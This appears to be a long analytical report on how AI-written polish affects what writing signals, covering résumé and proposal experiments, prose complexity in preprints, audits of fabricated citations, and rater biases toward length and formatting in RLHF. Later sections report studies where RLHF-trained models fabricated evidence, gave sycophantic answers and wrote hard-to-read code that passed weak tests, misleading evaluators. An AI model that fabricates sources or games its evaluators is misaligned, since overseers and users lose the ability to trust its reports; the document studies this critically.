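The jobseekers in that experiment wrote résumés of about 70 words, and most were not native English speakers. According to Abbas Nejad and colleagues, their error rate without help was 8.0%, compared with 2.8% for the Dutch students, so there were far more errors to correct. The experiment took place in 2021, when employers had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had written the text.

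The nine questions in *Making Talk Cheap* help explain the difference. Five were about tailoring, and four were about general qualities, including clear English. Before ChatGPT, employers paid a lot for tailoring but nothing measurable for the general qualities. If employers elsewhere were similar, the grammar checker improved something they hadn't been using to judge ability, whereas a tool that writes tailored proposals imitates what they were paying for.

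### Complex prose in scientific papers

*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 28,000 submissions from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. More clearly written papers were more likely to be accepted, even though referees are supposed to read the whole work and might be expected to care less about the prose. The study can't show whether referees rewarded the writing itself, because researchers who write clearly may also do better research.

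Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of how AI has changed this relationship, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before any peer review) from three archives covering most of the sciences, the social sciences and law. To identify papers written with AI help, they took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and recorded which words it used more or less often than people did. They then looked for the same pattern in later abstracts.

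They measured the complexity of the writing rather than its quality. They used the Flesch reading ease score, which depends only on sentence length and syllables per word, and reversed it so that harder text scored higher. This is an odd measure of good writing. By the same formula, ChatGPT made the Dutch students' letters harder to read, which would count here as more complex. But scientists who know their field well tend to use its long technical words, so readers can still learn something about the author from complexity.

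Among preprints posted since 2023 that showed no signs of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among preprints with signs of AI help, those with more complex writing were less likely to have appeared. Kusumegi and colleagues found this reversal in all three archives, and also when they measured syllables per word alone, certain grammatical constructions or promotional language.

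Publication by June 2024 is a poor measure of quality for a paper posted that spring, since peer review often takes many months. The researchers therefore accounted for the month of posting. They also repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024, including rejected papers, and found the same reversal. That analysis used referees' scores, so publication delay did not affect it.

The method for detecting AI help is a bigger weakness. It uses only abstracts, and it almost certainly misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily. Some papers in the "human" group therefore had a lot of AI help, and the AI group contains mainly papers whose authors kept the AI's wording. All the papers also predate AI systems that can carry out long research tasks, so the pattern may have changed since.

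### Why the relationship turned negative

If everyone can produce complex prose without effort, its likelihood ratio should be close to 1 and its correlation with quality close to zero. For the correlation to become negative, weak papers must also end up with more complex prose than strong ones.

Among AI-assisted papers, the more complex ones do worse, most likely because complexity in this group reflects how much of the writing the author left to the AI. More frequent AI use in weak papers would lower the publication rate of AI-assisted papers as a group, but it wouldn't explain why the more complex ones do worse than the rest.

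As an invented example, take 100 AI-assisted papers, half of them strong. Suppose that an AI draft is always complex, and that authors who rewrite it make it simpler. If 60% of the authors of strong papers rewrite the draft but only 20% of the authors of weak ones do, the outcome is:

| | Strong papers | Weak papers | Share that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft left as it was (complex) | 20 | 40 | 33% |
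| Draft rewritten (simpler) | 30 | 10 | 75% |

Complex prose now has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 (40% / 80%), so it counts against a paper. Every author got the same draft from the AI, so the difference comes entirely from what each author did with it.

Data from Freelancer.com give this some support. People who spent longer on an AI-written proposal ended up with less tailored text, yet Cui and colleagues found that more editing went with more job offers. Over 75% of AI-written letters went out within a minute of the applicant clicking the AI tool. When the same applicant spent about three minutes longer than usual, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average chance of 0.44%. This doesn't prove that the editing helped, since applicants may have edited more when a job suited them. But the same pattern would produce a negative correlation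 in scientific papers, because the least committed authors would edit least and their text would look best by a mechanical measure.

Alternatively, referees may have recognised AI prose and marked it down. Both of the study's quality measures are judgments by people who had seen the writing, so if they disliked the style, complex AI-assisted papers would do worse even if the research was just as good. The study can't separate this from the first explanation.

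The editor with fifty manuscripts would be wrong to start rejecting papers for their complex prose, because complexity is a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other, and she often can't tell which group a paper belongs to. Across the whole pile, the two relationships partly cancel out. If an overseer's material all comes directly from an AI system, and no human author has decided how much to rewrite, the selection that made the correlation negative is missing. The overseer should then expect complex prose to mean very little either way.

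### Authors writing in a second language

In the original example, two of the editor's ten good manuscripts were unpolished, and she would probably have passed over both. Authors writing in a second language were more likely to have good work passed over for this reason, and AI has helped them most.

Kusumegi and colleagues compared how many preprints researchers posted before and after they first showed signs of using AI, relative to similar researchers who showed none. Output rose by 43% to 89%, depending on the archive, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to a person's first language. The estimates may also be too high, because the study dates each researcher's AI use from a paper they posted, and people post papers when they are being productive.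 The number of papers also doesn't measure their quality. But the gap between the groups would be expected if writing in English had been limiting some researchers' output.

This benefits readers as well as authors. Someone judging whether a chemistry result is sound doesn't need to know how well the chemist writes English. The improvement in accuracy that Cowgill and colleagues found for writers from non-English-speaking countries is consistent with this. Part of the benefit could disappear if editors who no longer trust the prose start to rely on famous names and institutions.

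### Whether readers discount cheap writing

Readers who can't tell who used AI can still give less weight to all good writing. Whether they do seems to depend on their situation.

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found people who did not. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email, in one of four personal or professional situations, and to give their impression of the sender. Some participants learned that the sender had written the message alone, and some that AI had generated it. Others learned only that AI might have been involved, and the rest heard nothing about AI. The researchers compared the answers with a simple rule for a reader who is unsure:

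impression = (chance of human × impression if human) + (chance of AI × impression if AI)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader would give a sender 80 for a message they wrote and 40 for one they generated, and thinks there is a 46% chance that the message was generated with AI. The reader should then give the sender about 62. In the experiment, participants rated senders much lower when they knew the senders had used AI. But participants who heard nothing about AI rated the sender almost exactly as if the sender had written the whole message. Even those who had just read that AI might have been involved rated the sender too generously.

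Yet 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. That figure overstates how much they should have discounted the emails, because a person who used AI once in two weeks may have written dozens of other messages without it. The emails were also imaginary, so nobody lost anything by being too trusting.

Employers on Freelancer.com had money at stake, and they gave less weight to tailored applications after the AI tool arrived. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51% among employers who had hired someone on the site before then, and by 28.5% among those who had not. But the experienced employers had relied on tailoring more to begin with, and by Cui and colleagues' figures, both groups ended up giving it about the same weight.

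Few of these employers hired often enough to learn from a series of disappointing freelancers. But they could see dozens of applications side by side, and they probably noticed that far more of them suddenly discussed the job in detail. The participants in the email experiment saw a single message and had nothing to compare it with. That may be why ordinary readers adjust more slowly than people who review many similar pieces of work.

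The results for professional recruiters are harder to interpret. In their second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 human resources workers each grade five of the students' letters. Telling them that some of the letters were written with ChatGPT didn't change their grades. They already believed that 61% of applicants used such tools, so they may have been grading letters lower for that reason all along, or they may have known about AI use without acting on it. When asked to pick out the ChatGPT letters, they were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

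Other recruiters learned exactly which letters had involved ChatGPT. Compared with recruiters who knew only that some letters had, they gave higher grades to the best letters that students had written alone and were more willing to interview those students. They didn't mark down the letters that had involved ChatGPT. This suggests that suspicion had hurt the best unaided writers, but the evidence is thin because the top group contained only two letters of each kind.

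Discounting AI-assisted writing protects readers from being fooled on average, but it doesn't restore the lost information. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT. They rated those pitches slightly higher for quality, but their average estimate of the chance that a writer was an expert was 45% with or without ChatGPT, close to the true figure of 50%. However, they were worse at telling which writers were the experts when ChatGPT was involved. Experts' pitches scored 0.18 points higher than non-experts' on a five-point scale without ChatGPT, and 0.13 points higher with it. The evaluators seem to have noticed that the pitches were less useful, since the average amount they said they would pay for other evidence, such as a background check on a job candidate or market research on a business idea, rose from $37.27 to $39.37.

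## Citations as a sign that sources were read

The last of the editor's four surface features was a good reference list, which, according to Fortune (2026), is meant to show that the authors have read the work they cite. A newcomer to a field might need weeks in a library to find forty relevant references, though someone who knew the field could compile them from their notes. A chatbot can now supply forty references in under a minute, and some of the works may not exist.

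### Three claims in one citation

An author who cites a source claims that the source exists, that it contains what the author attributes to it, and that it is relevant to the point. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to the medical journal *The Lancet*, describes the first two claims as implicit in every reference.

A reader can check a citation in three steps, each of which takes more work than the one before. They can usually confirm that the paper exists by searching for its title, which takes about a minute. To confirm what it says, they have to get hold of it and find the relevant passage. To judge whether it bears on the writer's point, they also need to know something about the subject.

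In an invented example, an AI system writes in a report for a hospital that shorter night shifts cut medication errors by 30%, and cites a 2019 study of nurses. The study exists, and the citation gives the correct authors, journal and year. But the researchers only asked nurses how tired they felt and never counted errors, so the citation passes the first check and fails the second. Even if they had counted errors and found a 30% drop, the citation could fail the third check. The nurses in the study might have gone from sixteen-hour shifts to twelve-hour shifts, while this hospital already limits shifts to eight hours.

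Authors made all these kinds of mistakes before chatbots existed. Reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Some authors even cited works that didn't exist. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) found one such work cited in papers from 2019 and 2021, and suspects that people had copied reference lists without checking them or had merged two similar papers into one. A reference list therefore never proved that an author had read the sources, though even copying one required finding a relevant list.

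### Telling a fabricated citation from a typo

Anyone counting fabricated citations has to separate them from citations with misspelled titles or wrong years, and from citations of real works that no database lists. The main audits do this in different ways.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest checks of whether cited works exist. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched two large databases for each title, allowing for small differences in spelling. A language model then cleaned up garbled titles and discarded entries that weren't academic works, which left 1.5% of references without a match. The researchers looked for these on Google Scholar.

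Even before ChatGPT, searches failed to find some real works, so Zhao and colleagues didn't call any individual reference fabricated. They took the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT as the normal error rate and counted only the excess. If, for example, 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% were fabricated. The actual excess in August 2025 ranged from 0.21% on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law. Assuming the trend continued through December, they estimated 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025.

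According to CIDRAP, Topaz and colleagues looked up the identifier attached to each reference in PubMed Central and compared the paper it led to with the one cited. If the two didn't match, they searched four databases for the cited title. They classified the citation as fabricated if they couldn't find the title, and recorded a wrong identifier if they could. They found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 between January and mid-February 2026. The method's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged was a false alarm.

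Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their estimates differ by a factor of about twenty. Topaz and colleagues found 51 fabricated citations per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for that August. One likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier (HealthDay, *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, 2026). A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so fabricated citations are probably much more common among the references they left out. More than 1% of those references would have to be fabricated to explain the whole gap. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could also be too high if authors now cite more real material that the databases don't cover.

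*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used a program called RefChecker to audit accepted papers from three machine learning conferences and a security conference, USENIX Security. A reference failed only if the work didn't exist or its author list was substantially wrong; wrong years, wrong venues and small variations in names were ignored. If the databases didn't settle a case, RefChecker searched the web. Usually fewer than 1% of references failed, but in 2025 about one in twenty papers at USENIX Security and at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had at least two failed references.

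A small share of fabricated references can affect a much larger share of papers, because each paper has dozens of references. Suppose 100 papers have 50 references each, and 10 of the 5,000 references (0.2%) are fabricated. If those 10 are all in different papers, 10% of the papers are affected, compared with only 1% if they are all in the same paper.

### An audit that measured its own mistakes

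Software errors can make real citations look fabricated. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to a source. After a reader's question prompted a second look, İlter (2026) withdrew the figure that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. The program that checked the citations had extracted them from PDF files, often losing the spaces between words. As a result, many identifiers ran into the text that followed them and stopped working. The program also mistook fragments of tables for references. None of the 939 citations it flagged was found to be fabricated.

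İlter then read the references from the authors' source files and checked the doubtful ones by hand. Only 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were fabricated, and 11 of these were in two papers. Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine details of real works into one that doesn't exist. Two of the nine carried the correct arXiv identifier of the work they distorted, so a program that checked only whether the identifier worked would have passed them.

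| Audit | Papers | Fabricated share of references | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | 0.27% | No comparable figure |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, early 2026 | About 0.014% | 0.36% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Usually below 1% | About 5%, with two or more |
| İlter | 50 surveys on language models, 2025–26 | 0.14% | 8% |

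Fabricated citations have clearly become more common, though how common they are is much less certain. Studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Topaz and colleagues both found a steep rise that began around mid-2024.

Existing tools can't settle individual cases without a person either. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these, 33 had serious faults, such as a wrong title or an unverifiable source. One tool, RefChecker, flagged 32 of the 33 faulty references but also 36 of the 71 sound ones. A flag was only about 1.9 times as common among faulty references as among sound ones (97% versus 51%). A pass was about 16 times as common among sound references, so it was much stronger evidence. The test used only three documents. The audit by Russinovich and colleagues applied a stricter definition,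 so its error rate may be lower.

Naddaf and Quill (2026) had the same difficulty with a different tool in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. They used it to rank about 4,000 publications from 2025 and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. At least 65 cited a work that didn't seem to exist, but in 22 the suspicious references were genuine.

### How they got past reviewers

GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, found 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified the citations by what was wrong with them and suggested which quick checks they would pass.

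Of the 100 citations, 66 were completely invented, but most of these had plausible titles and might have passed a hurried reviewer who checked only whether the title suited the field. Another 27 mixed real and invented details, such as the names of real researchers on a paper they never wrote, and could have passed a reviewer who recognised the names. Ansari coded 33 of the 100 as having an identifier or link that belonged to a different paper. A reviewer who clicked on one would have found a real article and might not have compared the titles.

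But one citation gave its author as "Firstname Lastname", and nobody caught that either. The simplest explanation is that most reviewers don't check references at all, so even a crude fake can get through. They have little time, and before chatbots they had little reason to check, because few references pointed to works that didn't exist.

GPTZero's list contains only fabricated citations that got past reviewers, so it can't show how many fabricated citations reviewers caught. Zhao and colleagues come closer to measuring this by checking the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. They estimated that 85% of the fabricated citations were still there. The estimate leaves out papers that journals rejected, perhaps because of their references.

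### Penalties

In 2026, ACL, a major conference on language technology, withdrew its acceptance of more than 100 papers that cited nonexistent works. Software flagged possible problems in the final versions, and senior organisers confirmed that the works didn't exist (ACL, 2026). The authors have to resubmit through the normal process. ICLR also rejected submissions with fabricated citations that year, and arXiv has decided to ban researchers who use them, according to a *Nature* headline that Badalova and Mayr cite.

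NeurIPS was more lenient, although GPTZero notes that the conference's policy treats fabricated citations as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance. The blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) criticises how NeurIPS responded to the 2025 cases. It takes no strong position on whether those authors may correct their papers, but argues that NeurIPS should have made clear that it wouldn't tolerate fabricated citations in future.

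Medical journal publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers in which an audit by Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In a commentary on the audit, two former journal editors argue for retracting every such paper, because authors are responsible for everything in a paper. Topaz would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on the fabricated citations, and considers many of the other cases honest mistakes by people who didn't check what an AI tool gave them.

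The stricter rule has an advantage as a deterrent because it mainly penalizes fakers, as a good penalty does in the signalling models. An honest author only has to spend time checking the reference list, while someone who pasted it from a chatbot can lose an accepted paper. Checking also costs the conference little, about $0.04 per paper in one of Russinovich and colleagues' scans. Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, suggests making it even easier by having authors embed the official record of each cited work in their paper, so that software can compare the two.

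However, authors can run the same check before they submit. If a reference fails, they can ask the chatbot for a real one and cite that without reading it. The penalty gives them a good reason to check that their sources exist, but not to read them.

### Do citations make people trust AI answers?

Many AI systems now attach citations to their answers, and the person reading an answer is often the only one who could check them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust. In March 2024, they had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. For some people, the citations linked to relevant web pages. For others, they linked to pages the researchers had found for someone else's questions.

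Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, while random ones raised it by about 0.13. With this sample, the smaller difference could easily be due to chance, although the researchers conclude that even random citations increase trust. One citation raised trust about as much as five.

Participants could check a citation by hovering over it to see the web address, but they did so for only 10% of the answers with citations. They put less trust in the answers whose citations they checked. This doesn't show that checking lowered their trust because, as Ding and colleagues had predicted, people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. People who checked a random citation also didn't trust later answers noticeably less.

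In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and vote for the better answer. Across more than 12,000 votes, people tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model open the cited pages and judge whether they supported the claims. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.29, where 0 means no association), but irrelevant citations had almost as strong an association (0.27). Contradicting citations had no reliable association with votes.

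These are correlations, so answers with more citations may have won for other reasons. Some of the irrelevant citations were also hard to spot. For example, the cited page might cover a related topic, or the claim might go slightly beyond its source. A visitor would have had to read the page closely to notice the mismatch.

### Researchers judging answers in their own field

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a project in which 102 researchers chose between two AI answers to scientific questions. The researchers, by contrast, preferred answers with fewer citations but a wider spread of sources. Citing four papers once each, for example, gives a wider spread than citing one paper four times.

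The effects were small. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, and an answer with a spread one standard deviation wider was 1.8 points more likely to win. Hou and colleagues found the same pattern, with larger effects, in 169 comparisons from a second dataset, ResearchQA. The judges there also penalised mismatches between an answer's citations and its reference list, by 10 points per standard deviation.

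The judges in both datasets had access to the cited sources and knew enough to use them. Visitors to Search Arena could also follow the links, but they had probably asked about something they didn't know, and they could vote without opening any. Ding's participants saw only a web address. It makes sense that people who can't easily check citations, or don't bother to, would judge an answer by how many it has. No study has varied expertise and access separately, so it isn't clear which matters more.

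The studies also conflict less than they seem to. Every SciArena answer in the analysis had at least one citation, and Ding and colleagues found that the first citation made most of the difference. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether the sources supported the claims, so the researchers might also have failed to notice the near misses.

AI judges that can't open the sources also rely on how citations look. Hou and colleagues altered the references in one answer of each ResearchQA pair and asked four language models to choose again. Shuffling the words in the titles or giving wrong years made the models 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title led to the wrong page, made them only 2 to 4 points less likely to choose it.

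### When every source exists

A fabricated citation is a bad sign for the rest of a paper. Zhao and colleagues estimated that fabricated citations were 4.5 times as common in submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, although the moderators weren't systematically checking references.

The editor learns much less from a clean reference list than from a fabricated citation. Suppose that 5% of bad manuscripts and 1% of good ones contain a fabricated citation. If she finds one, the likelihood ratio is 1% / 5%, or 0.2, and the manuscript's chance of being good falls from 20% to about 5%. If she finds none, the ratio is 99% / 95%, or 1.04, and the chance rises to just under 21%. Only about two of her fifty manuscripts would contain a fabricated citation.

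Even that small benefit will disappear if AI systems stop inventing sources. Fabrication was still rising in August 2025, but a system can avoid it entirely by searching for papers and copying each reference from a database. Good and bad manuscripts would then have equally clean reference lists, and she would learn nothing about the author from a manuscript passing the check.

The check would still be useful, because it ensures that the source exists and can be read. The hospital manager who receives the report on night shifts can open the 2019 study and find that nobody counted errors. If the study didn't exist, the manager could establish only that the claim had no support. An author can make it much quicker to check whether a source supports a claim by quoting the relevant passage, just as linking a number to the run that produced it makes a result easier to trace.

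But someone still has to read the sources, because a real source can be cited for a claim it doesn't make. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than invented sources, and harder to detect. Even a manager who read every source would see only the studies that the AI had chosen. In papers with fabricated citations, Zhao and colleagues found that even the real references leaned towards authors who were already prolific and widely cited. If a less well-known team had found that shorter shifts made no difference to errors, the manager might never learn about that study, even if every citation in the hospital's report was real and accurate.

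## Length, formatting and confident tone when people judge AI answers

People who compare AI answers notice how long each answer is, whether it has headings and bold text, and how confident it sounds, as well as its citations. AI companies train their systems on such comparisons, so what readers find convincing affects what the systems produce.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare many answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict their judgments. The company then trains its AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

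### An unusual kind of sender

A job applicant who uses a chatbot is still a person with something to lose. An AI system that answers a question directly is a different kind of sender, and there is an argument that its polish can be worse than uninformative:

1. An AI system can make a wrong answer as long, tidy and confident as a right one, at the same cost.
2. It has no career to lose if someone finds the mistake.
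3. Training on human approval gives it more of whatever features raters reward.
4. Raters reward length, formatting and a confident tone even when these don't make an answer more accurate.
5. Training can therefore make wrong answers more convincing without making them right.

If only the premises about effort and careers were true, surface features would be uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of about 1. If the premises about training and raters are also true, those features could be misleading.

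In an invented example, a system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Before RLHF, 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones look convincing. A reader who accepts the convincing ones accepts 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 80% of what they accept is right. RLHF then raises the two rates to 90% and 70%. The reader now accepts 54 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so only 66% of what they accept is right. Approval has risen from 60% to 82%, but the system is right as often as before. Of the 22 additional answers the reader accepts, 16 are wrong, because the reader already accepted most of the right ones.

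In this example, a convincing answer is still about twice as likely to be right as an unconvincing one (66% compared with 33%). The likelihood ratio would drop below 1 only if wrong answers looked convincing more often than right ones, which could happen if the system padded its answers mainly on questions it can't answer correctly.

### Cost and careers

Length, headings and bold text take an AI system little effort to produce, but this is less true of arguments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that a small model often argued badly for its wrong answers before RLHF. In one case it began by defending choice A and ended by defending choice B. Arguing coherently for something false is harder than for something true, so a coherent argument from a weak system was some evidence that its answer was right.

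A company that sells an AI system has a reputation to lose. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). But customers can punish only the faults they notice. Training can likewise penalise a wrong answer, much as an employer would, but only if the rater catches it.

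### What people reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed how 1,396 people rated 29,347 AI answers in late 2023. Each person saw up to four answers to the same message and rated them from 1 to 100. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others got 5.56 more points, controlling for which model wrote it, its position on the screen and its other measured features. A one-standard-deviation increase in lists and headings added 1.93 points. The best and worst answers in a conversation were typically 52 points apart, so length accounted for only a small part of the difference.

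Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of "factual and informative" answers at 89 out of 100 on average. The survey didn't ask about length, but people judged longer answers to be more factual. They may have been right, since a longer answer has room for more facts. Confident tone seems to have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and others, which found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are.

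More recent evidence comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rose when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer.

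| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

Raising the odds by 11% turns a 50% chance of winning into a 52.6% chance, so each of these features alone changes few votes. The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, and it's impossible to tell from the votes which of these features people liked.

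Length mattered less on Compar:IA than the earlier ratings suggested it would, probably because the answers were already long. The median answer had 57 words in Chen and colleagues' data and 691 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 500 words, on Compar:IA. Extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among the shorter answers on Compar:IA, but by only 6.3% among the longer ones. Some of the preference for length in 2023 may therefore have been a reasonable wish for fuller answers.

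Bold text also mattered less to people who had talked to the models for longer. It raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one message, but by 3.1% after several. This resembles the experiment with the pictures of armour, in which people relied more on the blacksmith's hours when the picture was blurred. But visitors chose whether to continue a conversation, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

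### How leaderboards adjust for style

Websites like Compar:IA turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts votes from the difference:

log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

Style adjustment adds a term for each feature, such as bold text:

log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + weight × (bold in A's answer − bold in B's answer)

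A program finds the model strengths and the weights that best fit all the votes. It can estimate the weight for bold text separately from the models' strengths because each model uses more bold in some answers than in others.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, or odds of 1.5, and always uses one standard deviation more bold text. If that much extra bold text multiplies A's odds by 1.19, its adjusted odds are 1.5 ÷ 1.19 = 1.26, or a 56% chance of winning. Rankings usually use a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, the adjustment shrinks A's lead from 70 points to 40.

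If voters just like bold text, those 30 points don't reflect better answers. But A might use bold to pick out the dose and the main warning in an answer about a medicine, and voters might prefer that answer because they can find what they need. A might also use more bold in answers that contain more useful information. The votes and the amount of bold text could be the same in all these cases, so the program would estimate the same weight and subtract the same 30 points. It can't separate bias from real quality because its only inputs are the features and the votes.

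Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with test scores that don't depend on votes. If the adjustment mainly removed bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with those scores. On the broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven measures, but each covered only 10 to 38 models and the differences could be due to chance. Another limitation is that the scores measure ability, which is only part of what makes an answer useful.

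Some models rank very differently depending on whether the adjustment is on. On the live site in July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The Epoch comparison included neither model, so it can't show which of their positions was more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and running experiments that vary the formatting while keeping the content the same.

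### What raters teach a reward model

Some companies tell raters to reward formatting. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes over 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA collected for training AI systems. Raters were told to call an answer "much better" if it was entirely correct and the other contained a major mistake, and to use the same label for major differences in readability and formatting. Using one label for both is reasonable if the aim is a pleasant answer, but a reward model that is given only the label can't distinguish between the two reasons.

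The researchers tested their reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. When both answers were short, the model trained on the English comparisons scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the incorrect answer was longer, and to 54.9%, only slightly better than chance, when it also had formatting. For a reward model trained on comparisons in other languages, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 76.7%. The bias therefore depends on which comparisons a company collects, and the company can reduce it.

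An AI system trained with the English reward model picked up the longer style. When asked for a folk tune in a simple text notation, the original system gave the tune, then a short explanation. After training, it gave an introduction and a guide to the notation, with headings, before the tune.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters also tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful.

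*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured several kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to over 80%. But in a test based on an online marketplace, the trained system also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words, and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The increase in weasel words shows that RLHF doesn't simply make a system sound more confident, since vague answers can please raters too.

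### Testing whether training makes mistakes harder to catch

In the best-known experiment on this, Wen and colleagues trained two small, now long outdated models, one to answer questions about a long passage and the other to write programs. They had people judge the answers before and after RLHF.

For each question about a passage, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too many to read in that time. Ten students with Python experience had 10 minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

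For the passages, the researchers used two reward models, one that learned from judgments of similar answers and one that learned from general chatbot votes. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests of their own.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
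| Passages, reward from similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from chatbot votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers after the models were trained, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The evaluators' error rate was 58.5%, worse than tossing a coin. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on each one after the training, 558 seconds instead of 540, so they hadn't become lazier.

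The trained model made its wrong answers about passages more convincing by inventing better evidence, such as statistics, and arguing more consistently. But the model trained for programming wrote code that was harder to read. The students couldn't follow the logic, so they relied on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed them all. Training on approval can also make work harder to inspect, and an overseer who looks only for excessive polish would miss this.

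### A flaw in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the passage task and found that it had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered reliably from what remained. The reward models didn't see the passages at all. The model being trained couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded.

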